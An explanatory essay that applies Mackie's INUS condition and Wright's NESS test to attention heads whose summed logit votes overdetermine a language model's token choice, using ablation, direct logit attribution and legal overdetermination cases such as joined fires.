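# INUS and NESS accounts of causation applied to attention heads that add their votes to a prediction

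## The problem: a prediction that survives the loss of any one head

INUS and NESS are closely related accounts of causation. The philosopher J. L. Mackie published INUS in 1965, and the legal scholar Richard Wright published NESS in 1985. On both accounts, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. Lawyers and philosophers use them when the conditions present were more than enough to produce the effect, as when two fires burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed.

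Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also produce cases of this kind. When a model picks its next word, many of its internal parts may together push toward the same word more strongly than the choice requires, so removing any one of them would not change the word. The problem is to say which of those parts caused the choice.

### Heads, logits and ablation

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack many layers of computation. For each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. This list is a running sum to which every layer adds. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. Each head gives every position in the text so far a weight, then blends what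 those positions hold according to the weights. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. The heads in a layer work separately, which lets a researcher switch off one head while the others keep running, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

After the last layer, the model turns the running sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the token with the highest logit is also the most probable. This token is the winner, and in the experiments below it counts as the model's answer. The winner's margin over a rival token is its logit minus the rival's. A margin of 2 makes the winner about seven times as probable as the rival.

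Researchers find out what a head does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with a stand-in, here called its reference value, and running the model again on the same text. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the usual stand-ins, which are zero, the head's average output over a sample of ordinary text, and its output on a slightly different prompt, such as "The managers" in place of "The manager", where the right verb changes from "is" to "are". The choice matters because "without this head" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what replaces the head's output. Zero is the simplest option but a questionable one, since a head that outputs exactly zero puts the rest of the model in a state that never came up in training.

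The result of an ablation also depends on where in the layer it is done. A layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix before adding it to the running sum. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the layer's output after this multiplication. The matrix had already mixed the heads by then, so the code removed part of many heads' output rather than all of any one head's. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the head-by-head effects from this incorrect ablation had almost no correlation with those from the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

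### Seven heads and a quota of five

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The capital of France is", and the only candidates are "Paris" and "Lyon". Everything in the model apart from seven particular heads puts "Lyon" ahead by 4.5 logits. Each of the seven heads, measured against its reference value, contributes a vote of exactly 1 logit to the margin of "Paris" over "Lyon". With all seven votes, "Paris" wins by 2.5 logits. It needs at least five votes to win, and this minimum is the quota.

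The example also assumes that a head's vote stays at 1 whatever happens to the other heads. Real models are more complicated, but the puzzle arises even in this simple case.

| Heads ablated | Votes left | Margin of "Paris" over "Lyon" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2.5 | Paris |
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | Paris |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | Paris |
| 3 | 4 | −0.5 | Lyon |
| 7 | 0 | −4.5 | Lyon |

Ablating any one head leaves six votes, one more than the quota, so no head is necessary for "Paris". No head is sufficient either, because a single vote would leave "Lyon" ahead by 3.5.

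Under the but-for test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The model would still have answered "Paris" if any one of the seven heads were removed, so on this test none of them is a cause. If all seven were removed, "Lyon" would win by 4.5, so the group is a cause. This result is hard to accept because the group consists only of those seven heads.

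David Lewis's 1973 theory, the best known of this family, refines the but-for test but still does not count any of the seven heads as a cause of "Paris". Lewis thought that but-for dependence is enough for causation, but that a cause can also work through a chain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, *c* causes *e* if some series of events leads from one to the other and each event in the series depends on the one before. Here, the total is exactly seven only because every head votes, but "Paris" does not depend on the total being exactly seven, since six votes would have been enough.

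### Two fires

The seven heads are a case of overdetermination, meaning that the conditions present are more than enough for the effect, and some could be removed without changing it. The standard legal example is two fires that join and burn down a house, when either alone would have been enough. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the house to burn down. Courts reject this result and hold both people liable when each culpably started such a fire.

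Preemption is a similar but distinct case, in which one condition brings about the effect and thereby stops another from doing so. Suppose the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. The but-for test again implies that neither fire was a cause, since either fire alone would have destroyed the house. Yet hardly anyone would say that both fires caused the destruction here, because only the first reached the house in time. A good test of causation therefore has to count both fires as causes when they join, but only the first when it destroys the house before the second arrives. The house would have burned without the first fire in both cases, so that fact can't distinguish them.

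In a transformer, the late fire is most like a backup head, which *Copy Suppression (2023)* defines as a head that responds to the ablation of another head by imitating what the ablated head did. All seven heads' votes are in the total from the start, so the heads are not backups for one another.

Unlike the joined fires, either of which could have burned the house alone, no head could have produced "Paris" alone. Some writers, including Mueller, reserve the word "overdetermination" for effects with several causes that are each sufficient alone, which excludes the seven heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law describes "mixed" cases, in which there are three or more factors and any two are enough for the harm, so none is necessary. Seven heads with a quota of five have the same structure with larger numbers. Courts impose liability in mixed cases as well.

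Lewis thought that cases like the joined fires make poor tests for a theory of causation, because people have no clear judgement about them. Judges evidently do, but they also have a motive unrelated to causation, which is to stop two arsonists from walking free because each can blame the other. That motive doesn't apply to attention heads. A better reason than the courts' verdicts for counting every head as a cause is that each added one vote to the total that decided the answer, and all seven votes were added in the same way.

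### What an ablation with no effect shows

This matters because researchers commonly ablate heads one at a time and rank them by how much the model's behaviour changes. If they measure behaviour by which token wins, each of the seven heads scores zero, and a researcher who takes a zero to mean "this head does nothing" will dismiss exactly the heads that produced the answer. Kadem and Zheng describe the two-part version, in which either of two redundant parts looks unimportant when removed alone and both look important when removed together. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws the general lesson from the case of a house with a grease fire in the kitchen and a simultaneous lightning strike on the roof. A change after an intervention is evidence that the part played a role, but the absence of a change is weak evidence that it played none.

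A real case comes close to the example. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both pictures and text. They showed the models, for instance, a blue strawberry, asked what colour a strawberry usually is, and kept the examples where the model correctly gave the usual colour. In one model, Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together flipped 68.4% of these answers to the colour in the picture. For 85.5% of the flipped answers, ablating any one head alone was not enough to change the answer. The single ablations still shrank the margin, by 0.2 to 1.7 logits across heads, so the heads were contributing to the answer.

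The fit with the seven heads is loose. Many of the 21 heads steer later parts of the model instead of writing the answer into the running sum themselves, so they can't be treated as 21 separate votes. Not every model spreads the work so widely, either. In PaliGemma 3B, ablating one head alone flipped 58.7% of the answers.

An easy solution may be to measure the margin instead of checking which token wins. In the seven-head example, ablating any one head reduces the margin from 2.5 to 1.5, so this measure detects every head. Mueller wrote his paper to warn about missed causes, but he concedes that when several parts of a network push toward the same effect, their contributions usually add up and each has a measurable effect. Huang recommends a graded measure for a similar reason. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying examples right, and with accuracy that high, removing a head can considerably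 reduce the model's confidence without changing a single answer.

This seems to be the right measure for finding heads, but it doesn't settle what caused the answer. A head that adds 1 to the margin is a but-for cause of the margin's being 2.5, but not of the model's answering "Paris" rather than "Lyon", which is usually what people want explained. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, redescribes the effect in a similar way, asking whether the house would have burned down exactly when and how it did instead of whether it would have burned down at all. The standard objection is that if you describe the effect finely enough, everything becomes a cause of everything else. For attention heads, the exact margin is already too fine a description, since a head that pushed toward "Lyon" also helped make the margin what it was, and nobody would list that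 head among the causes of "Paris".

Another option is to ablate heads in groups. In the example, removing three at a time is enough to flip the answer. In a real model, a researcher doesn't know which groups to try, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10^43 of them. One shortcut, used in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), is to build a single group step by step, each time adding the head whose removal does the most further damage once the earlier ones are gone. This can find heads that one-at-a-time screening misses. But suppose the search stops at heads 1, 2 and 3, whose joint removal changes the answer to "Lyon". Removing any other three, such as heads 4, 5 and 6, would have had the same effect, so the search has found one way to change the original answer but not yet a list of what caused it.

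Mackie and Wright instead look for a set of conditions that was enough for the effect and check whether the candidate was needed within that set, even if the effect could have occurred without it. Mueller mentions theories like Mackie's but sets them aside, on the ground that it would be difficult to get evidence that separates causes from strong correlations. This is less of a problem in a language model than almost anywhere else, because a researcher can ablate the heads outside a set and see whether the token still wins. It remains open whether tests built on sufficient sets would count as causes all the heads that helped "Paris" to win and no others.

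## How the votes of many heads become one chosen token

The "Paris" example assumed that each head's vote was 1 and that the quota was five. A researcher can calculate both for a real model from its internal values, with some approximation.

### From head outputs to logits

To choose a token, a model adds up its heads' outputs, normalises the total, turns the result into one score per token, and compares the scores.

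The adding happens in the residual stream. At the last position in the text, the stream starts as a representation of the current token. Besides the outputs of its heads, each layer adds the output of an MLP, which is a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. If $e$ is the starting list, $a_h$ the output of head $h$, and $m_l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$, the final stream is

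$$x = e + \sum_h a_h + \sum_l m_l$$

This sum is exact. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that approximation is introduced only at the next step, when a researcher tries to divide the normalised result among the heads.

Normalisation brings the stream to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the list from every entry, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring layers, so the division is the only real complication.

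The model also has a list of numbers $u_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies each entry of the stream by the matching entry of $u_y$ and adds up the products, an operation written $u_y \cdot x$. With the subtraction and the learned weights folded into $u_y$, the logit is

$$\text{logit}(y) = \frac{u_y \cdot x}{\sigma} + b_y$$

where $b_y$ comes from the learned constant and is the same for every text. Since $x$ is a sum of outputs, $u_y \cdot x$ is a sum too, and each head has its own term in it:

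$$\text{DLA}_h(y) = \frac{u_y \cdot a_h}{\sigma}$$

Researchers call this direct logit attribution, or DLA. They use the value of $\sigma$ from the original run, as if it would stay the same without the head. The method is "direct" because it counts only what the head adds to the final sum. If a later layer uses the head's output, that effect is counted in the later layer's term.

An attention head combines information from several positions, so a researcher can also split its contribution by position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to calculate how much each of two stretches of a prompt adds to a logit.

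### The margin and the quota

A head's vote between two tokens is the difference between its contributions to their logits. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, calculated such differences for models that had to choose between a memorised fact and a false claim in the prompt. One prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, a research model, they calculated the difference between the head's contributions to "Warsaw" and "London". A head that added 3 to both logits would contribute a lot to each but have no vote, because it would not favour either city.

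This calculation treats an absent head as one that outputs zero. For any reference value $r_h$, the vote for "Paris" over "Lyon" is

$$v_h = \frac{(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Lyon}}) \cdot (a_h - r_h)}{\sigma}$$

and the margin is

$$M = B + \sum_h v_h$$

where the sum covers the heads under study. $B$ collects everything else: the starting list, the MLPs, all other heads, the learned constants, and whatever the heads under study would still contribute at their reference values. "Paris" wins when $M$ is above zero, so the votes have to total more than $-B$, and this is the quota. In the example, $B$ is −4.5, which is why it takes five votes of 1.

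So the quota changes with the text, the researcher's choice of which heads to treat as voters, and the reference value. Suppose the votes of 1 were measured against zero, and each of the seven heads contributes 0.4 to the margin on ordinary text. Measured against its average, each head then has a vote of only 0.6. The remaining 0.4 per head, or 2.8 in all, moves into $B$, which rises from −4.5 to −1.7. The margin is still 2.5, but now three votes are enough, and a researcher would have to ablate five heads instead of three to get "Lyon". The correct quota is five if an absent head is taken to add nothing, and three if it is taken to add its average contribution.

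Yu and colleagues also found a single head in Pythia-1.4b that seemed to decide the answer. Multiplying its output by −0.7 flipped the answer from the memorised capital to the one in the prompt for 86% of a sample of prompts. The other heads might still have been enough to produce the memorised capital if this one had been ablated, because multiplying by −0.7 lowers the margin more than ablating does. Removing a vote of 1 lowers the margin by 1, while turning it into −0.7 lowers the margin by 1.7. Among the seven heads, removing any two leaves "Paris" ahead by 0.5, but reversing two in this way puts "Lyon" ahead by 0.9.

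### Logit, probability or token

Whether the seven heads overdetermine the effect depends on what counts as the effect. They don't overdetermine the exact logit or the exact margin. With $\sigma$ held fixed, removing a head changes the margin by exactly its vote, whatever the other heads do, so every head with a non-zero vote makes a difference.

If the effect is the probability of "Paris", every vote still makes a difference, but by a varying amount. A model calculates a token's probability by raising $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of its logit and dividing by the total of these numbers for all tokens. The total cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

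$$\frac{p(\text{Paris})}{p(\text{Lyon})} = e^{M}$$

Each vote therefore multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" by $e^{v_h}$. A vote of 1 makes them 2.72 times as high.

| Votes left | Margin | Odds of "Paris" to "Lyon" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 92% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 38% |
| 0 | −4.5 | 0.01 | 1% |

Each vote multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the change in probability depends on how many votes are already in. The fifth vote adds 24 percentage points, the seventh adds 11, and the first adds less than 2. With more than two candidate tokens, a head has a separate vote for a token against each rival, and it can raise the token's odds against one rival while lowering them against another.

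Only the third possible effect, which token ranks highest, has a threshold. Once the votes pass it, further votes don't change the winner, so overdetermination arises here.

A researcher can set other thresholds by choosing a probability for "Paris". A probability of at least 80% requires a margin of at least 1.39, which takes six votes. A probability of at least 90% requires a margin of at least 2.2, which takes all seven, so every head then passes the but-for test. The seven votes therefore include two spare votes if "Paris" only has to win, one if it has to reach 80%, and none if it has to reach 90%.

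Chatbots often sample, which means they draw a token at random according to the probabilities instead of always choosing the top one. The model in the example would then output "Lyon" about 8% of the time. Before the draw, the heads affect only the chance of each token, and every vote for "Paris" raises its chance. After the draw, there is a threshold again. Suppose the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "Paris" if the number is below the probability of "Paris". Four votes are enough if it picks 0.3, but all seven are needed if it picks 0.9.

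Overdetermination can therefore still occur with sampling, but each draw has its own quota. In about 11% of draws, when the random number falls between 0.82 and 0.92, each of the seven heads is a but-for cause of "Paris". In the other draws that produce "Paris", the output would have been the same without any one of the heads. This assumes that removing a head would not change the random number, which seems reasonable because the heads don't influence it.

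### Should the exact logit be the effect?

If overdetermination arises only at a threshold, perhaps researchers should always explain the exact logit instead of the choice of token. This is the lawyers' remedy of describing the effect in finer detail. Suppose two hunters shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot was necessary for his death, but both were necessary for his "death by two bullets". Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, objects that describing the injury this way assumes the causal conclusion it is supposed to prove. He also illustrates the objection that enough detail makes everything a cause: if the injury is the man's "death while wearing pink suspenders", the suspenders contributed to it.

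The charge of circularity has little force against logits. A logit of, say, 14.2 doesn't refer to any head, unlike the phrase "death by two bullets", which already mentions both candidate causes. A researcher can read the logit off the model before knowing which heads contributed to it. Nobody invented it to get a particular verdict, since the model has to calculate it to produce its answer.

A head that adds 3 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Lyon" is a but-for cause of the exact logit of "Paris", but it does not affect which of the two is chosen. If the effect to be explained is instead the margin between the two logits, this head no longer counts as a cause, but the heads that pushed toward "Lyon" still do.

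Wright also points out that the legally relevant injury is the death itself, not a death at a particular time. Similarly, the margin or the probability is the right effect to explain if someone asks why the model was so confident, but not if they ask why it answered "Paris".

Describing the outcome in more detail also doesn't always show that it depended on the cause. In one of Wright's examples, Bob poisons Mary's tea, but Dave shoots and kills her before she drinks it. If the poison would have killed her at the same instant, then even her death at that exact time did not depend on the shot. Similarly, if a backup head supplied exactly the missing vote after an ablation, the margin would not change at all.

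### What normalisation changes

Everything above holds $\sigma$ fixed, but $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so removing one head changes it slightly and therefore changes the size of every other head's vote.

To see when this matters, let $S$ be the difference between the two tokens' scores before the division, $(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Lyon}}) \cdot x$, and let $b$ be the difference between their constants, $b_{\text{Paris}} - b_{\text{Lyon}}$. Then

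$$M = \frac{S}{\sigma} + b$$

If $b$ is zero, normalisation doesn't affect which of the two tokens wins, because $\sigma$ is always positive and dividing by a positive number doesn't change the margin's sign. "Paris" wins whenever $S$, an exact sum of contributions, is above zero. Dividing by $\sigma$ scales the votes and the quota by the same factor.

If $b$ is not zero, "Paris" wins when $S$ is greater than $-b\sigma$, so the threshold changes with $\sigma$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 in the original run, and 4 of the 4.5 logits in favour of "Lyon" come from the constant, so $b = -4$. Removing three heads leaves $S$ at 3.5, so "Lyon" would win by 0.5 if $\sigma$ stayed at 1. But if their removal also lowers $\sigma$ by 15%, $S/\sigma$ is about 4.1, and "Paris" narrowly wins with four votes. If removing two heads instead raised $\sigma$ by 15%, "Lyon" would win even though "Paris" had five votes.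 The constant in this example is deliberately large, and the quota would barely move with a small one.

GPT-2's LayerNorm has such a constant. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the average and usually has no constant, so their quotas don't have this problem. Constants that a model adds before the division, such as those inside its MLPs, don't cause it because they are part of $S$.

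Probabilities change with $\sigma$ whether or not there is a constant. If $S$ stays at 2.5 while $\sigma$ rises from 1 to 1.25, the margin falls to 2 and the odds of "Paris" fall from about 12 to about 7. A component can therefore affect the probabilities without voting for anything. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons", which affect all logits about equally, in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. Replacing any of them with its average made the model's predictions worse. The researchers then retrained the model with a fixed number in place of $\sigma$, and the same replacement had no effect in that version, which shows that the neurons had been working through the normalisation.

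If the scale $\sigma$ can vary, a head with no vote can still change the exact margin by changing $\sigma$. A head with a vote could in principle leave the margin unchanged, if its effect on $\sigma$ happened to cancel the vote. A non-zero vote is therefore certain to change the margin only when $\sigma$ is fixed.

Baroni and colleagues also measured the error DLA makes by ignoring changes in $\sigma$. For every head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences, they compared the DLA score for the correct next token with the true effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average true effect. In the version with a fixed scale, the error was zero.

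The 49% error concerns single logits and may be smaller for votes. It comes from rescaling the scores that all the other components gave the token, and any part of those scores that is the same for every token cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. Some evidence also suggests that DLA-style scores have the right pattern even when their size is wrong. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared two measurements of individual neurons on the task of completing a span of years with a later year. One projects the neurons' output straight onto the vocabulary, and the other ablates their direct path to the logits. The results differed in magnitude but were otherwise essentially identical.

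### Do models really add up votes?

The formulas would apply even to a model in which one head determined the prediction and the other heads' votes were close to zero. The best evidence that models combine many sizeable votes comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their dataset has 106 handwritten prompts covering 10 relations, including the sport someone plays and the capital of a country. They kept only facts for which the right answer's logit was among the model's ten highest, and it was usually the highest.

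They calculated each head's DLA and split it by where in the prompt the head got its information. This gave three kinds of head. Subject heads draw on the subject, here the Colosseum, and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", even when those facts are irrelevant. For example, some subject head promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about what country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads draw on the words "is in the country of" and promote many countries, without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs, like the relation heads, promote many answers of the right type. "Italy" gets the highest logit because it is the token that all of these promote.

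In one mixed head, adding the parts of its output changes which token wins. For the prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the part that comes from the relation gives "games" 1.08 logits and "basketball" 1.03. The part that comes from his name ranks "basketball" first, with 0.40. In the total, "basketball" leads "games" by 1.43 to 1.35.

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit (measured relative to the average logit), relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLPs 30%. These shares cover only the support for the answer and leave out several components that lowered its logit relative to the average.

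Chughtai and colleagues then cut each group's direct path to the logits and measured the loss, which grows as the model gives the right answer less probability. For questions about which country something is in, the loss rose by 250% when they cut the path from the subject heads, 710% for the relation heads, 375% for the mixed heads and 207% for the MLPs. For questions about sports, cutting the path from the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%.

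This is good evidence that the support comes from several sources, but not of overdetermination. The experiments removed whole groups of heads and measured the loss, which doesn't show how often the top token changed. Votes can also be additive when every one of them is necessary. In the paper's toy example, a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false". The quota is two votes out of two, so both are necessary for "true" to win. The paper's definition of additivity excludes parts that do exactly the same thing, since a second copy only makes the model more confident. Seven heads with equal votes for "Paris" over "Lyon" would meet the definition only if their effects on other tokens differed.

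A study of arithmetic comes closer to showing more votes than a prediction needs, although most of these votes come from neurons in the MLPs. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave Llama3-8B and three other models prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the later MLPs then promote possible answers. Each neuron follows a crude rule. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. It takes many such rules together to pick out 158.

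Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right, and they could match 91% of these neurons to a rule that a person would recognise. When they removed all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy on the prompts that the rule applied to fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. Most answers stayed correct, which they attribute partly to the other rules still adding to the correct logit and partly to some neurons not responding to prompts that fit their rule. Removing a neuron that doesn't respond to a prompt takes away no vote, so the share of answers that stayed correct overstates how many votes could be spared.

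They also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer. The margin formula would predict this, since the winning token depends on the sum of the votes, not on how many components cast them.

More recent work has found heads that vote by elimination. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a transformer that fills digits into a grid of rows, columns and boxes, and found heads that each track a particular part of the grid. If a digit already appears in a column, the head for that column lowers the digit's logit in the column's other cells and raises the logits of the missing digits. Replacing two such heads with their average outputs shifted the logits of the digits they suppress by 1.4 and 1.7,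 compared with about −0.2 for other digits. A digit can therefore be chosen because many heads lower the logits of its competitors.

It is less clear how far direct votes explain larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that did favour the right sport, but apparently because earlier heads had already passed it information about the player, so its vote was not independent of theirs. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a much larger model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions, and identified 32 heads and 13 MLPs with large direct effects on the correct answer. Each component's total effect, measured by replacing its output and letting the rest of the model respond, only roughly matched its direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, so removing them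 reduced the model's support for the correct answer far less than their votes would suggest.

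## The INUS condition and the NESS test

Mackie and Wright both define causes through sufficient sets, but they disagree about cases where a second sufficient set was present and did not contain the candidate cause. In the "Paris" example, the votes of heads 1 to 5 are enough for "Paris", but so are the votes of heads 2 to 6, which leave out head 1.

### Mackie's house fire

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) begins with a house fire that experts conclude was caused by an electrical short circuit. According to Mackie, they mean that the short circuit, the presence of inflammable material, the lack of a suitably placed sprinkler and some other conditions were together enough for a fire, and that the rest would not have been enough without the short circuit. They don't mean that the short circuit was sufficient by itself, because the house would not have burned without inflammable material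 nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. They also don't mean that it was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have set the house on fire too.

Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. He acknowledged that "necessary" is slightly too strong, because a lit match might have completed the same set of conditions. He required only that the short circuit not be redundant, meaning that the rest of the set would not guarantee a fire without it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, points out that removing a condition from a set is different from supposing that it did not happen. Removing the short circuit leaves a description that doesn't mention short circuits, and the test is whether that description still guarantees a fire.

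Mackie also gave a formula. Let $P$ be the fire, $A$ the short circuit, and $X$ everything else in its set. Two letters side by side mean that both conditions hold, so $AX$ is the whole set. Mackie called this a minimal sufficient condition because it is enough for a fire and has no superfluous members. Let $Y$ be all the other minimal sufficient conditions joined by "or", such as an overturned stove next to a curtain, or lightning and dry straw. If fires never start without some sufficient condition, then a fire starts exactly when

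$$AX \text{ or } Y$$

is true. $A$ is an INUS condition of $P$ if this holds for some $X$ and some $Y$, and neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. In the "Paris" example, $A$ could be head 1's vote, $X$ the votes of heads 2 to 5, and $Y$ all the other ways of reaching five votes.

You can know that $A$ is an INUS condition without knowing what $X$ and $Y$ are. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who it is. The experts don't need a complete list of the conditions that helped the short circuit, let alone of every other way a house can catch fire.

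The definition excludes some obvious causes. If $A$ is enough alone, it needs no $X$, and if $P$ can't come about in any other way, there is no $Y$. The yellow fever virus causes yellow fever only in people who lack immunity, but nobody gets the disease without the virus, so the formula is just $AX$. Mackie therefore used the phrase "at least an INUS condition" for any factor that fits one of four formulas: $AX$ or $Y$, $A$ or $Y$, $AX$, or $A$ alone. A single head with a vote of 5 would fit the second formula, because it could reach the quota without help.

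### The causal field

No short list of conditions guarantees a fire, since a nuclear explosion could destroy the earth a moment before the fire starts. Mackie's solution was that every causal question takes some background for granted, which he called the causal field. If someone asks why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, the answer may be that he was recently exposed to radiation. If they ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, the exposure can't be the answer. Mackie conceded that it is generally arbitrary whether a feature belongs to the field or counts as a possible cause, but it can't be both at once.

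A researcher makes the same choice when dividing the margin into votes and $B$, the term for everything else. If the seven heads are the voters and the MLPs are part of $B$, the researcher is asking why "Paris" won given what the MLPs did, and no MLP can be among the causes. A researcher who treats the MLPs as voters too is asking a different question, so the two researchers can list different causes without disagreeing.

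Without a field, tests based on sufficient sets produce an endless number of causes. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, give the example of a switchman who fails to pull a switch, so that two trains collide. The collision would not have happened if Bill Gates had been monitoring the switchman, so Gates's absence also belongs to the sufficient set. They don't regard this as a serious defect, because courts have other ways of selecting the causes that matter. For a language model, the field rules out most of the irrelevant causes. The power supply was necessary for "Paris", but anyone asking which heads produced the answer already assumes that the model has power.

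### Mackie's four requirements

Being at least an INUS condition is not enough to have caused a particular fire, since short circuits can start fires in general without having started this one. Mackie suggested that "$A$ caused $P$" often makes four claims:

1. $A$ is at least an INUS condition of $P$ in the relevant field.
2. $A$ was present on this occasion.
3. The other conditions in its set, $X$, were present too.
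4. No sufficient condition that lacks $A$ was present.

The fourth requirement still allows more than one sufficient condition to be present, provided that $A$ belongs to all of them. Mackie's example is a cricketer who is both a good batsman and the team's wicket-keeper, the fielder who stands behind the opposing batsman. He is injured during a match and can't bat, and his substitute drops a catch that he would have taken. Either the loss of his batting or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match. The injury was part of both sufficient conditions, so it still caused the defeat.

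The requirement does exclude overdetermining causes that belong to separate sufficient conditions. If lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the straw, neither event meets the requirement. If two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same time, neither bullet meets it. It would also exclude all seven heads, since the other six always include five that are enough for the prediction. Mackie accepted such results because people would ordinarily hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death. He added that we are free to adopt a further rule that counts each bullet as a cause.

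The hesitation is weak evidence for the fourth requirement. People may be reluctant to say "This bullet caused his death" only because it suggests that the bullet did so without the other one, even if they think that each bullet was a cause.

Braham and van Hees (2009) report in *Degrees of Causation* that Mackie dropped the fourth requirement in his 1974 book *The Cement of the Universe*. Strevens also summarises the book's INUS account without it, defining a cause as a non-redundant part of a set of true conditions that are together sufficient for the effect. But Mackie did not conclude that overdetermining factors are causes in the ordinary sense. Ennis (1982), in *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination*, quotes a passage in which Mackie is prepared to say that $X$ caused $Y$ only if $X$ was "necessary in the circumstances for and causally prior to" $Y$. This adds a requirement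 about causal order to the but-for test. The two accounts are compatible because, as *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* explains, Mackie distinguished our idea of causation, which the passage concerns, from causation as it is in the objects.

In 1965 Mackie considered two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others to commit the crime if they had not, and he said that their actions caused the crime. Strevens reports that by 1974 Mackie denied this, although on Strevens's reading the INUS definition clearly counts their actions as causes. So anyone who argues that an overdetermining factor is a cause because it is an INUS condition is using Mackie's definition to reach a verdict that he rejected.

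### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

The NESS test comes from law. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea behind it in 1959, six years before Mackie's paper. Wright traces the idea to David Hume and John Stuart Mill. Hume argued that nobody directly perceives a causal force. People judge that one event caused another because they believe the sequence fits a general law of the form "if these conditions hold, then this effect follows." To exclude irrelevant facts, the law should list only conditions that are needed for the list to be sufficient. Mill added that there may be several sufficient sets of conditions, even on a single occasion.

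Hart and Honoré apparently assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the effect or sufficient without its competitors. Wright dropped this assumption because of cases such as *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case. Each of 26 mill owners had discharged a small amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No discharge would have done this alone, and probably none was necessary, but the court held that all the owners had caused the injury. Wright reasoned that some number of discharges, $N$, was enough, so each discharge was necessary for the sufficiency of a set containing it and $N - 1$ of the others. His test counts each of the seven heads as a cause for the same reason.

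In 1985 and 1988, Wright defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, which gave the test its acronym. In 2001 he reworded the definition so that a condition is a cause if and only if it was "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing ..." that was sufficient for the effect. He thanked Fumerton and Kress for the technical objections that made the change necessary.

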